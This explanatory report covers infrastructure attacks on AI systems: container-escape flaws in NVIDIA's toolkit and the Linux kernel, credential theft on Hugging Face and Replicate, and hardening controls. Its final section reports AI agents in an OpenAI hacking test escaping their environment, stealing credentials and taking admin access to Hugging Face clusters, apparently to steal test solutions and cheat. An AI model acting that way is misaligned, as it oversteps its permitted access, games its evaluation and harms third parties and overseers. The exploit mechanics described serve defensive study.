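# Infrastructure attacks on AI systems: how weak host and hypervisor configuration exposes model weights, training data and serving

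## Where model weights, data and serving sit on a shared server

An infrastructure attack on an AI system targets the operating systems, virtualization software and management tools of the servers that run a model. Prompt injection and jailbreaking work through the text a model receives, but an attacker who controls the server doesn't need to send the model anything. Anyone who copies the files containing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. The same server also handles users' prompts, the model's answers, passwords and keys for other systems, and often training data. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers demonstrated such attacks on model-hosting platforms, GPU software and hypervisors, and criminals broke into exposed GPU servers.

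GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic, are expensive, so several customers or teams, called tenants, often share one physical machine. The risk each tenant faces from the others, or from the machine's owner, depends on the layers of software between them.

### One request through the layers

When a user sends a question to a chatbot that a company runs on rented hardware, the question arrives at the network card of a physical server. That server and the operating system running directly on it are the host. The core of this operating system, the host kernel, controls memory, disks and devices. A hypervisor on the host creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is part of the kernel, so a serious fault in KVM is also a fault in the host kernel. Each virtual machine is a guest with its own operating system. The guest runs a container,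 which is a packaged process with its own view of files and network. Serving software in the container turns the question into numbers, runs them through the weights in GPU memory and sends the answer back by the same route.

Encryption protects a user's question in transit. The serving software, or a proxy just in front of it, decrypts the question, which then sits in ordinary memory as plain text. Weights are similarly protected only until they are used. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to the company's service for running containers, notes that its storage encrypts customers' files by default. But the serving software cannot compute with encrypted weights, so it has to load them unencrypted.

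| Layer | What lies there in readable form | What its administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Weights and intermediate results in GPU memory; main memory; any unencrypted disk | Copy or swap disks, replace firmware, start the machine with other software |
| Host kernel | Memory of every process on the host; disk images, mounted datasets, host keys and logs | Read and change all of it, load drivers, stop any process |
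| Hypervisor | Memory, processor state and virtual disks of ordinary guests | Read or alter a running guest, choose the kernel it starts with, pause or delete it |
| Guest operating system | Weights and training data on the guest's disks; memory of its containers; credentials for cloud storage | Read and change everything in this guest |
| Container | Model files, settings, access tokens in files or environment variables | Read what the operator has mounted into the container, and change what is writable |
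| Serving software | Prompts, answers, hidden system instructions, loaded weights | Record conversations, swap the model, alter answers |

Attackers can also enter many servers at the lowest layer, through two small computers inside them: the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators manage the machine remotely, and the data processing unit (DPU), which handles its network and storage traffic.

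Whoever controls a layer normally also controls the layers above it. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, that the host traditionally has unlimited access to guest data. The host also typically supplies the guest's firmware, kernel and kernel boot options before the guest runs. The exception is a confidential virtual machine, a guest whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the host from reading it. Its owner can check which software the machine has started through attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware.

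That exception does not cover an intruder who becomes administrator inside the guest, where the encryption does not hide the weights. Google Cloud offers confidential machines with encrypted GPU memory, but warns that they do not protect against flaws in the application or against authorised users with access to the node, the machine on which the containers run. It therefore tells customers to also restrict shell access to containers, remote login to the machines and node-level debugging.

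Stolen credentials can extend an attack beyond one server. A container that fetches its weights from cloud storage holds a token for that storage, and the token may also give access to other models and datasets. Google Cloud's guide recommends keeping keys and secrets outside the cluster and giving each workload credentials for only the resources it needs. It also recommends making those credentials short-lived, which limits how long a stolen token works. Prompts can also spread beyond the server through logs. The same guide recommends that operators leave prompt and answer text out of logs unless a policy explicitly permits it.

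Many GPU servers lack some of these layers. When an operator runs containers directly on the physical machine, there is no hypervisor or guest, and the host kernel is the layer directly below the tenants' code.

### Containers, virtual machines and the GPU driver

All containers on a machine use the same kernel, and Linux restricts the processes inside them to keep the containers separate. Namespaces limit what a process can see, control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use, and capabilities limit which administrator powers it has. The process still uses the shared kernel to access every file and network connection, through hundreds of different system calls. A flaw in the kernel code behind one of those calls, or a restriction that the operator has loosened, can let the process escape to the host and from there reach every other container.

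Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a tenant can have full administrator rights over that kernel, or crash it, without affecting other tenants. To escape, an attacker has to find a flaw in what the hypervisor exposes to the guest, mainly virtual devices and the handling of certain processor instructions. This is usually a smaller target than a whole kernel. Dill's *Container vs virtual machine?*, an explainer from a security firm, rightly ranks virtual machines above containers for isolation, but calling the hypervisor "a hard boundary" is too strong, because hypervisors are software and attackers have escaped from virtual machines too.

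Operators who have to run untrusted code can add a layer of isolation between that code and the host. One option is a microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices, which leaves less code to attack and makes it quick to start. Firecracker is a well-known program for running microVMs. Another option is gVisor, an open-source program from Google that handles most of a container's system calls itself, so few reach the host kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* uses gVisor and microVMs to protect the host kernel from containers that run unknown or untrusted code.

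GPUs weaken this arrangement. A program that uses an NVIDIA GPU sends its commands to NVIDIA's driver, part of which runs inside the kernel with full privileges. A container therefore needs direct access to the GPU's device files, plus driver libraries that match the host's. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides both. According to the security company Wiz, a component of the toolkit works from the host to mount devices, libraries and programs into the container while the container is still starting, before all of its restrictions apply. Code with the host's privileges thus handles a file system that the tenant supplied.

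gVisor does not remove the problem either. In gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document, the developers explain that the program passes GPU commands on to the host's driver, and they list isolation beyond what the driver and the hardware provide as a non-goal. The current manual, gVisor's *GPU Support*, shows how they contain the exposure. By default a sandbox gets two groups of driver functions, for computing and for management utilities; an operator can add graphics and video, and the manual warns that each addition opens more of the host's driver to the sandbox.

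The alternative is passthrough, in which the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU to one guest and the guest loads the driver into its own kernel. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* requires the user to build a bundle of two NVIDIA kernel modules, driver libraries and firmware, and the feature is still experimental. With passthrough, a driver fault first endangers the guest's kernel rather than the host's. Passthrough is less flexible, however, because a GPU passed through whole can serve only one guest.

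It is less clear how much the driver matters on machines that don't run GPU jobs. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* objects that NVIDIA's modules sit in the host kernel of every node in a cluster, including nodes that never run a GPU job. Edera sells isolation software, so it benefits from raising this concern. An operator can avoid that part of the exposure by installing the driver only on GPU machines, but the objection still holds for those machines.

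### Four harms that follow from control of the host

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, sorts threats to AI systems into nine categories in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a catalogue of security measures. The software security company ReversingLabs summarises these categories. An attacker who controls a host can directly carry out four of them: model theft, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data and denial of service. Others, such as insecure plugins, mostly concern the application.

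Model theft is accessing or copying a model without authorisation. An intruder with administrator rights on the host can copy the weight files from a guest's unencrypted virtual disk. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. The owner's copy keeps working, so the service may show no sign of the theft.

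Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns wrong patterns. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise malicious software and keeps the training files on storage mounted on the host. An intruder could relabel some malicious samples as harmless without changing the training code, and the next training run would produce a model that misses similar malware. Editing the finished weights can have a similar effect without another training run.

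Sensitive data can be exposed while the system is processing it, as well as when it is stored. Even if the operator of a medical chatbot encrypts its database and network traffic, an intruder on the host can still read patients' questions from the memory of the virtual machine that runs the serving software.

Denial of service takes the least skill. The host's administrator can pause the guest, take away its processor time or delete its disk, and memory encryption does not prevent this. Reshetova and Bilbao state that the host keeps full control over a confidential guest's resources and can withhold them at any time, so they leave such attacks outside the guest's threat model. The remedy has to come from backups and a second host that can take over the service.

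### Hardening and the AI Controls Matrix

Hardening means removing functions and privileges that a system does not need, choosing safe settings for the rest and keeping the software patched. For virtual machines, a typical example is enabling only the ports, protocols and services that the work requires. This example comes from a cloud security control reprinted in *Cloud computing*, a collection of standards from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunication agency.

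Control I&S-04 of the AI Controls Matrix, "OS Hardening and Base Controls", states the duty most directly for AI systems. Its current wording, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), begins "Harden host and guest OS, hypervisor or infrastructure control plane". The control plane is the software operators use to manage the machines. The control also requires operators to follow the best practices for each component, back these with technical controls, and make them part of a security baseline, a fixed minimum configuration. The guidelines add patching and activity logging for the hypervisor, automated scripts that enforce the baseline, and continuous checks for machines that no longer match it.

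Older documents number this control differently. Bregkou (2026) explains in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that the matrix extends the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, where the same domain has the prefix IVS, and that version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243. An earlier edition of the cloud matrix also had a separate hypervisor control. According to csf.tools' *IVS-11*, it restricted access to hypervisor management consoles through measures such as two-factor login and firewalls, and the alliance later divided it between the general hardening control and a control on least privilege. I&S-04 alone therefore doesn't cover who may log in to the console, which falls under the identity controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, auditors should confirm under IAM-09 that providers strictly limit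 and log root-level access. Separation between tenants has its own control, I&S-06.

I&S-04 covers both settings and patches. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a third-party comparison based on the matrix's previous version, links it to the entries for baseline configuration, configuration settings and flaw remediation in the main United States catalogue of security controls. I&S-04 is very general. For actual values, the Cloud Security Alliance refers operators to vendors' guides and to the CIS benchmarks, which are setting-by-setting checklists from the Center for Internet Security, so the protection is only as good as the checklist for the particular hypervisor or kernel.

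Rules written specifically for AI mostly leave this layer to other rules. By Bregkou's count, 110 of the 247 controls have no counterpart in the AI risk framework and generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 85 have none in the European Union's AI Act. She considers these gaps unsurprising because NIST covers infrastructure security in other publications and the Act, as she reads it, does not prescribe it. The counts come from the matrix's publisher and depend on its judgement of what matches.

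### Three causes

The remedy for a host weakness depends on its source. *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, a NIST report by LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), divides vulnerabilities into software flaws, security configuration issues and misuse of software features. These categories fit AI servers with some adaptation.

An insecure setting is a choice the operator could have made differently, such as letting anyone open a management page without a password. The software works as its makers intended, and the operator can close the gap by changing the configuration. An unpatched flaw is an error in the code, such as a failure to check input. It stays open, however careful the configuration, until the supplier releases a corrected version and the machine is running it.

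The third cause is a design limit. LeMay and colleagues trace feature misuse to trust assumptions. In their account, designers provide a useful feature by trusting someone, and an attacker abuses that trust. For example, an ordinary hypervisor has access to guest memory so that the host can manage its guests, but this access also exposes them to whoever takes over the host. NIST's category includes features that an operator can switch off, but only the limits that no setting removes matter here. To avoid them, the tenant has to choose another design, such as a confidential virtual machine or a server that nobody else shares.

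These categories can overlap. Some flaws lie in code that runs only when the operator has turned on an optional feature, so either a patch or a setting will stop the attack. LeMay and colleagues write that a system may at times have no known software flaw, but it always has weaknesses in its settings and design limits. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the best-known severity score, addresses only software flaws, so a GPU server whose management page is open to the internet can pass a scan for high-scoring vulnerabilities.

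## Container escape on shared GPU servers: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws

Between September 2024 and July 2025, researchers reported four flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, each of which could let a container escape to the host. All four are in steps that the toolkit performs on the host while a container starts. On a GPU server that several customers share, one escape can expose every customer's models and data. Updating the toolkit fixes these flaws, but the containers on a server also share a Linux kernel. In spring 2026, researchers disclosed kernel flaws, nicknamed Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, that provide another way to escape to the host.

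### What the toolkit does when a container starts

A container starts from an image, a package of files and settings prepared in advance. The image's builder cannot know which driver version a server will run, so the toolkit adds the driver libraries when the container starts.

Wiz describes how a container starts when the toolkit is used with Docker, a common program for running containers. Once installed, the toolkit becomes Docker's default runtime, the program that creates containers. Each time a user starts a container, the toolkit adds a step called a hook to the container's description and passes the description to runc, the standard Linux program for setting up containers. runc gives the container its own view of files and processes, then runs the hook, which mounts the GPU's devices and driver files. runc finishes applying the security restrictions only after the hook has run, and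 then starts the tenant's program. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the toolkit's runtime has the same role under containerd, which often runs the containers in Kubernetes, the software that distributes containers across a cluster of machines.

The hook needs root privileges (full administrator rights on Linux) because ordinary users cannot mount the host's files and devices into another process's file system. A mistake in how the hook handles the tenant's files can therefore affect the host.

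Operators can also use the Container Device Interface (CDI). With CDI, the toolkit writes a file that lists in advance which devices and files a container needs, and the runtime follows it. NVIDIA notes that this file may also include hooks, but CDI bypasses some of the faulty code.

### CVE-2024-0132 and its incomplete fix

Wiz's researchers had seen AI hosting services run several customers' containers on one GPU, and they wanted to know whether this gave one customer access to another's models, prompts or datasets. According to Wiz, they noticed so many places where a container might escape through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that they set the GPU question aside. They reported the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September.

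The flaw was a gap between checking a file and using it. To support older software, the toolkit mounts some libraries from the container's own image to another place inside the same container. It checked the locations of all these files first, then mounted them one after another. A malicious image could change what a location pointed to after the check but before the mount, causing the toolkit to mount the host's entire file system into the container.

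The container received this file system as read-only, which was enough for an attacker to steal weights and also to take over the machine. Programs on the host send commands to the container runtime through special files called sockets, and Linux allows this even when the socket is on a read-only mount. An attacker could tell the runtime to start a new container with full privileges and control the host from there.

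NVIDIA's security team then found that its first fix was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details of the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, until NVIDIA had released version 1.17.4 of the toolkit. Until then, servers with the first fix were still vulnerable to container escape, and a scan that checked only for CVE-2024-0132 would not have flagged them.

Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that versions up to 1.17.3 were vulnerable in their default configuration. Version 1.17.4, which contained the second fix, was still vulnerable if the operator turned on the optional feature allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container, which restores the old handling of the container's own libraries. Trend Micro advises operators to leave such features off unless they need them.

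Wiz also confirmed that the 2024 flaw let an attacker mount host files into a gVisor sandbox. On some Linux distributions, however, the final step to full control did not work without changes.

### NVIDIAScape

Wiz demonstrated a simpler escape in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that the prize was $30,000. NVIDIA published its security bulletin for the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, on 15 July and rated its severity 9.0 out of 10. Two days later, Wiz released the details under the name NVIDIAScape.

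The fault concerns environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. A container image can define these variables for the software inside the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's hooks, which prepares compatibility libraries, ran as root on the host but also received the image's variables. Some variables tell Linux to load extra code into a program, so a malicious image could supply both the code and the setting that loaded it into the root process.

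The attack needed no memory corruption or precise timing, and Wiz demonstrated it with a three-line build file. The general remedy is to start privileged processes with a clean set of environment variables. Wiz notes that another type of hook already runs that way, whereas the vulnerable type inherits the image's variables unless configured otherwise.

NVIDIA fixed another escape flaw in the same release. Li (2025), in *CVE-2025-23267*, describes a hook that updated the container's list of available libraries by running a host program on the container's files. The program wasn't confined to the container, so if the image contained suitable links, it could follow them and overwrite files on the host.

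The versions in the table come from Wiz, Trend Micro, Li and NVIDIA's own record of NVIDIAScape, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) republishes.

| Flaw | Fault | Vulnerable toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Files could change between check and use | Up to 1.16.1; not in CDI mode | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same gap, which the first fix left open | Up to 1.17.3; 1.17.4 with an optional feature on | 1.17.4, with that feature off |
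| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | A root process accepted the image's settings | Up to 1.17.7; in CDI mode, only before 1.17.5 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | A root process followed links out of the container | Up to 1.17.7; in CDI mode, only before 1.17.5 | 1.17.8 |

Many Kubernetes clusters install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which has its own version numbers. For NVIDIAScape, NVIDIA's record lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable, and version 25.3.1 contains the fix. Wiz's first post also lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable, probably by mistake, since Wiz's later database entry matches NVIDIA's record.

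Operators who could not update immediately could disable the hook behind NVIDIAScape by setting disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook to true in the toolkit's configuration file. The GPU Operator accepts the same feature name in its own settings. This stopgap does not address CVE-2025-23267, which is in a different hook. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* lists no mitigation that meets the company's standards for usability and stability, so its customers have to rely on the update. Red Hat's system for AI work was not vulnerable, because it runs a newer toolkit in CDI mode and does not use the faulty hook.

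Red Hat also rates the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical", despite its score of 9.0, because an attacker first needs low-level access to a container. That reasoning is reasonable for a company that runs only its own images, but it hardly applies to a cloud service that rents out GPU containers, because every customer has that access.

### The 37% estimate and reports of exploitation

The Hacker News and TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) both attribute to Wiz the estimate that NVIDIAScape affected 37% of cloud environments. Neither explains how Wiz counted, and the best clue is the estimate for the 2024 flaw. SecHub's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host*, a reposted news article, gives that estimate as 33% and attributes it to Wiz's analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments.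 The headline of Wiz's post on the 2024 flaw gives "over 35%".

If Wiz used the same method in 2025, the 37% is probably the share of environments in which it found a vulnerable version of the toolkit, rather than a share of servers or GPUs. An environment with one test machine could therefore count as much as a large GPU cloud. The figure also doesn't show how many of those environments ran images from strangers or put several customers on one machine, the conditions under which the flaw is most dangerous.

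Wiz found several cloud providers, which it does not name, where an attacker could exploit the 2024 flaw in the toolkit. At some of them, the attacker could take full control of a Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants.

There are no confirmed reports of criminals using NVIDIAScape. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation on 18 July 2025, but that was only one day after the details came out. Wiz's more recent database entry, *CVE-2025-23266*, also reports no confirmed attacks, though it notes that several people have published working demonstrations. Wiz labels the entry as AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the company's research posts. The lack of reports is not strong evidence of safety. The malicious image can arrive through a public image library or an ordinary customer account, so scanning the internet for exposed servers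 would not reveal the attack, and a provider that discovered one might not announce it.

### What other tenants lose

Suppose four companies each rent two GPUs on an eight-GPU server, and each runs its model in a container directly on the host. An attacker can open an account with a credit card stolen from one company, or plant a malicious image among the container images that company uses, and then use NVIDIAScape to become root on the host. The attacker can then read or alter the other three companies' weights, training data and users' prompts.

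Customers on other servers may also be at risk. Wiz points out that an attacker can use secrets stored on the host to reach the cloud service's control systems, and from there the source code, data and secrets of other customers. In a Kubernetes cluster, the attacker may be confined to one machine or able to reach all of them, depending on what the host's credentials permit.

A single-tenant server limits the damage because it holds no other customer's models, but the escape still works and the tenant's own models remain exposed. Wiz gives the example of a user who downloads a malicious image and loses control of their workstation. A company that tests an unfamiliar image on the same server as its production model takes a similar risk, even if it owns the server. Wiz advises operators to start by patching the machines that run images from untrusted sources, whether or not those machines are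 reachable from the internet. Trend Micro recommends scanning images before deployment and blocking dangerous ones, which helps only against attacks the scanner recognises.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: escape through the shared kernel

A fully updated toolkit does not protect the kernel underneath it. On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed CVE-2026-31431, or Copy Fail, with a working demonstration. The flaw had been in Linux since version 4.14 in 2017. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), Theori researcher Taeyang Lee found it using AI-assisted analysis.

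When Linux reads a file from disk, the kernel keeps a copy in an area of memory called the page cache to make later reads faster. All processes on the machine share this cache, including those in different containers. Because of an error in the kernel's encryption code, an ordinary user could write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read. By altering the cached copy of a program that runs with root privileges, the user could become root.

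Srnka, the head of engineering at E2B, a company that runs isolated environments for AI agents, explains in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) why this is especially serious for container hosts. A change that one container makes to the page cache can reach every other tenant on the machine. The file on disk stays the same, so an investigator who examines only the disk will find nothing wrong.

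Copy Fail has a severity score of 7.8, lower than NVIDIAScape's 9.0, but attackers started using it almost immediately. On 1 May, two days after the demonstration appeared, CISA cited evidence of active exploitation and added Copy Fail to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). OffSeq's *Exploitation of ‘Copy Fail’ Linux Vulnerability Begins*, a summary of a news report, says Microsoft had seen limited exploitation, mostly people testing the published demonstration. Kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 contain the fix. Operators who had to wait for an update could disable the vulnerable kernel module, algif_aead.

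That stopgap did not help against Dirty Frag, which became public about a week later. Dirty Frag combines two flaws that also let an ordinary user write to the page cache. CVE-2026-43284 is in the kernel's code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and CVE-2026-43500 is in its code for RxRPC, a network protocol. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a warning from Ubuntu, a Linux distributor, that on machines running other people's containers the flaws "may additionally facilitate container escape scenarios". The quoted warning does not describe an observed attack.

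Operators also had to act before they could patch. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) notes that most distributions had no official patch on 8 May, and recommends disabling three kernel modules where the system does not need them. On 13 May the university advised keeping them disabled even on kernels with the Dirty Frag fix, because of a variant called Fragnesia. Disabling the modules can interrupt any software that uses them, such as a private network based on IPsec.

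Reports of attacks using Dirty Frag are less certain than those for Copy Fail. Daily Security Review's *Dirty Frag CVE-2026-43284 Exploited in Wild, Linux Patches Out* presents exploitation as confirmed and describes intruders changing login configuration files and reading web session data. But Microsoft said only that the limited activity it saw "may be indicative" of such techniques, in a statement of 11 May quoted in Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). The reported activity involves ordinary business software, so it shows a danger to Linux servers in general rather than a campaign against AI systems.

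### A virtual machine around each container

After both of its toolkit discoveries, Wiz advised operators to assume that a container will have a flaw and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, between tenants. The kernel flaws strengthen the case for this because they affect containers that never use a GPU.

If each tenant's container runs inside its own virtual machine with GPU passthrough, the toolkit runs in the guest along with the driver. An attacker who uses NVIDIAScape becomes root in the guest, where the only models and data are the attacker's own. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag affect only the guest's page cache. The attacker needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach another tenant.

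Srnka makes this case for E2B, which runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM. E2B also builds its guest kernels without the module that contains Copy Fail. Leaving out the module protects against that flaw, while the separate kernel also limits the effect of flaws that nobody has found yet. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Srnka reports no independent test, but the argument about separate page caches follows from how virtual machines work. The uses he lists are mainly code execution, web browsing and long-running agents. A GPU service would also need passthrough, which allows only one guest per whole GPU.

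The protection also depends on whether customers share a virtual machine. Some providers run several customers' containers inside one large virtual machine, and an escape there exposes all of those customers. If a guest holds credentials for the whole cluster, an attacker can use them without attacking the hypervisor. The hypervisor needs patches too, as the Januscape flaw shows.

Customers usually cannot inspect these arrangements. Srnka suggests that customers of container-based services ask whether the provider has patched every host kernel, how long the machines were exposed, and whether one tenant could have written to another's page cache during that time.

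## Untrusted models on hosting platforms: Hugging Face and Replicate

Hosting platforms run models that strangers upload, and these models can contain code. In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded their own models to Hugging Face and Replicate and found ways to reach other customers' models, prompts and results. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face through uploaded datasets and gained administrator access to parts of its production systems. OpenAI had not intended the attack. In both Hugging Face cases, getting from one container to the wider cluster depended mainly on credentials accessible from the container, rather than on a container-escape flaw like those in NVIDIA's toolkit.

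### Why running a model can mean running its maker's code

Some model file formats store instructions as well as weights. Many developers who use PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, save their models in Pickle, a general Python format. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python runs them when it loads the file. Whoever made the file can add instructions that have nothing to do with the model. Wiz notes that Python's documentation warns about this. No patch can remove the behaviour without breaking the format. Safetensors, the other popular format on Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and their labels, so loading a Safetensors file does not run code from it.

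A safer file format solves only part of the problem, because many platforms deliberately let customers upload code. Replicate's customers use Cog, an open-source tool, to package a model and the code that runs it in a container. Hugging Face Spaces builds and runs a whole application from a customer's instructions.

In 2024, Hugging Face scanned Pickle uploads and marked the dangerous ones, but it still let users run them because many people relied on the format. Testing a model's answers would not have exposed the danger. Wiz altered a copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, to answer ordinary questions normally but run commands when a prompt contained a chosen keyword.

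A platform therefore has to assume that every uploaded model is hostile and limit what the model's code can reach. In CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, recommends isolation and segmentation to every provider that runs users' models in a shared environment.

### Hugging Face in 2024: node credentials and a shared registry

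Wiz uploaded its altered GPT-2 as a private model and ran it through the Inference API, a service that lets people try models on the platform. The model's code ran in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, on a cluster in Amazon's cloud.

The researchers got further because a setting let pods reach the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where software on a rented virtual machine can look up facts about the machine and fetch temporary credentials for it. They fetched the node's credentials, used its default permissions to look up the cluster's name, and then took on the node's identity in the Kubernetes cluster. This let them list the cluster's pods and read the secrets attached to their own pod. Kubernetes uses secrets to store passwords and keys, and Wiz concluded that an attacker could have used them to move through the cluster.

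Wiz recommended using version 2 of Amazon's metadata service with a hop limit, which caps how many network steps a reply can take. A limit of one lets replies reach programs running directly on the node but not pods, which are usually one step further away.

Wiz describes pod access to the metadata service as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default on Amazon's Kubernetes service. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs a credential theft from a model-serving pod on Microsoft's equivalent service. A second set of identity credentials had left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in the pod. The attack used no catalogued vulnerability and no container escape.

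Spaces had a different weakness, in its build process. Wiz found that running applications were well isolated in their containers. But Hugging Face also ran customers' code while building each application into a container image, and the build environment could connect to an internal registry that stored the finished images. The registry's access rules were so broad that any build could download or overwrite every customer's images. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy, which would then have run with that customer's data and keys. Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries and limiting who can use them.

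Wiz's summary somewhat overstates the attack. It mentions "container escape techniques" and a compromise of the entire service, but the researchers got out of the pod by using the node's identity, not by breaking the container's isolation. They showed that they could reach other customers' models but do not describe opening any.

TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that the company fixed the problems. Wiz says that Hugging Face strengthened its platform, but lists its own recommendations rather than the specific changes Hugging Face made. Hugging Face also began using Wiz's commercial products to scan for insecure settings and known vulnerabilities.

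### Replicate in 2024: other customers' prompts and results

Wiz reported a flaw to Replicate in January 2024 and published its research in May. The Hacker News (2024) describes how the researchers uploaded a malicious Cog container, which ran their code on Replicate's servers. CyberMaterial adds that this code had elevated privileges.

Two features of Replicate's internal network then put other customers' data at risk. According to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's account, model containers shared a network namespace with other software, and Replicate did not encrypt its internal traffic. The shared namespace let code in a model container see connections that belonged to Replicate's own programs.

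One of those connections led to Redis, a database that Replicate used as a queue for its customers' requests. Masterhacks' *Investigadores detectaron una vulnerabilidad en un servicio Replicate de IA* reports that Wiz could insert arbitrary commands into the connection, which was already open. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* states that exploiting the vulnerability would have given access to the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers.

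An attacker who could read the queue would have seen whatever customers sent to their models, such as medical notes or unpublished source code. With write access, the attacker could also have changed a prompt before the model received it, or an answer before the customer did. For example, if an insurer used a hosted model to flag suspicious claims, the attacker could change "suspicious" to "normal" for selected claims. Comparing the model file with a trusted copy would not detect this, because the weights would stay the same.

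Replicate deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours. It encrypted all internal traffic, which keeps a neighbouring container from reading a connection or inserting commands into it. It also removed network privileges that model containers did not need. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

These changes protected the queue from other containers, but not from someone who controlled the host. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a Wiz presentation, shows how the researchers reached Replicate's Redis queue again, this time by using a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU software to escape their container. The queue remains a valuable target because it holds every customer's requests.

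### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Two years after Wiz's research, Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. The intruders were AI agents (models that can use tools and run programs) taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They left the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service inside it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who believe the agents inferred that the test's solutions might be on the platform and tried to steal them to cheat.

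The times below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the account Hugging Face released on 27 July.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset causes a production server to return its own settings and credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a production server |
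| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to internal clusters |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
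| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

The agents entered through the dataset server, which reads uploaded datasets so that visitors can view their contents. A dataset could point to files on the machine processing it, and the list of permitted addresses applied only to remote locations, so the machine returned the contents of its own files, including credentials. The server's software also evaluated text in a dataset's configuration as a template, which let the agents run code.

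Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes both faults as ways to run code. Later accounts from OpenAI and Elastic correct this, describing the first fault as a way to read files only. Blocking unexpected programs would therefore not have stopped the first theft of credentials.

After that, the agents rarely needed another software vulnerability, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Like Wiz's researchers in 2024, they fetched node credentials from the metadata service. The security vendor Anzenna notes in *The agent was cheating on a test* that the node's cloud permissions blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. OpenAI also reports that one agent could read only its own node and pod, and that the cluster refused its requests for secrets. But another agent used a compromised pod's access to request tokens for other software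 in the cluster. It then entered a privileged workload and became root on the node.

The agents gained much wider access through a shared connector in the tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. The connector had an account in system:masters, the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. According to noze, a provisioning error had put it there, and the stolen credential gave full control of several internal clusters. OpenAI's summary describes narrower access, listing administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. By OpenAI's count, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

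### What the agents reached

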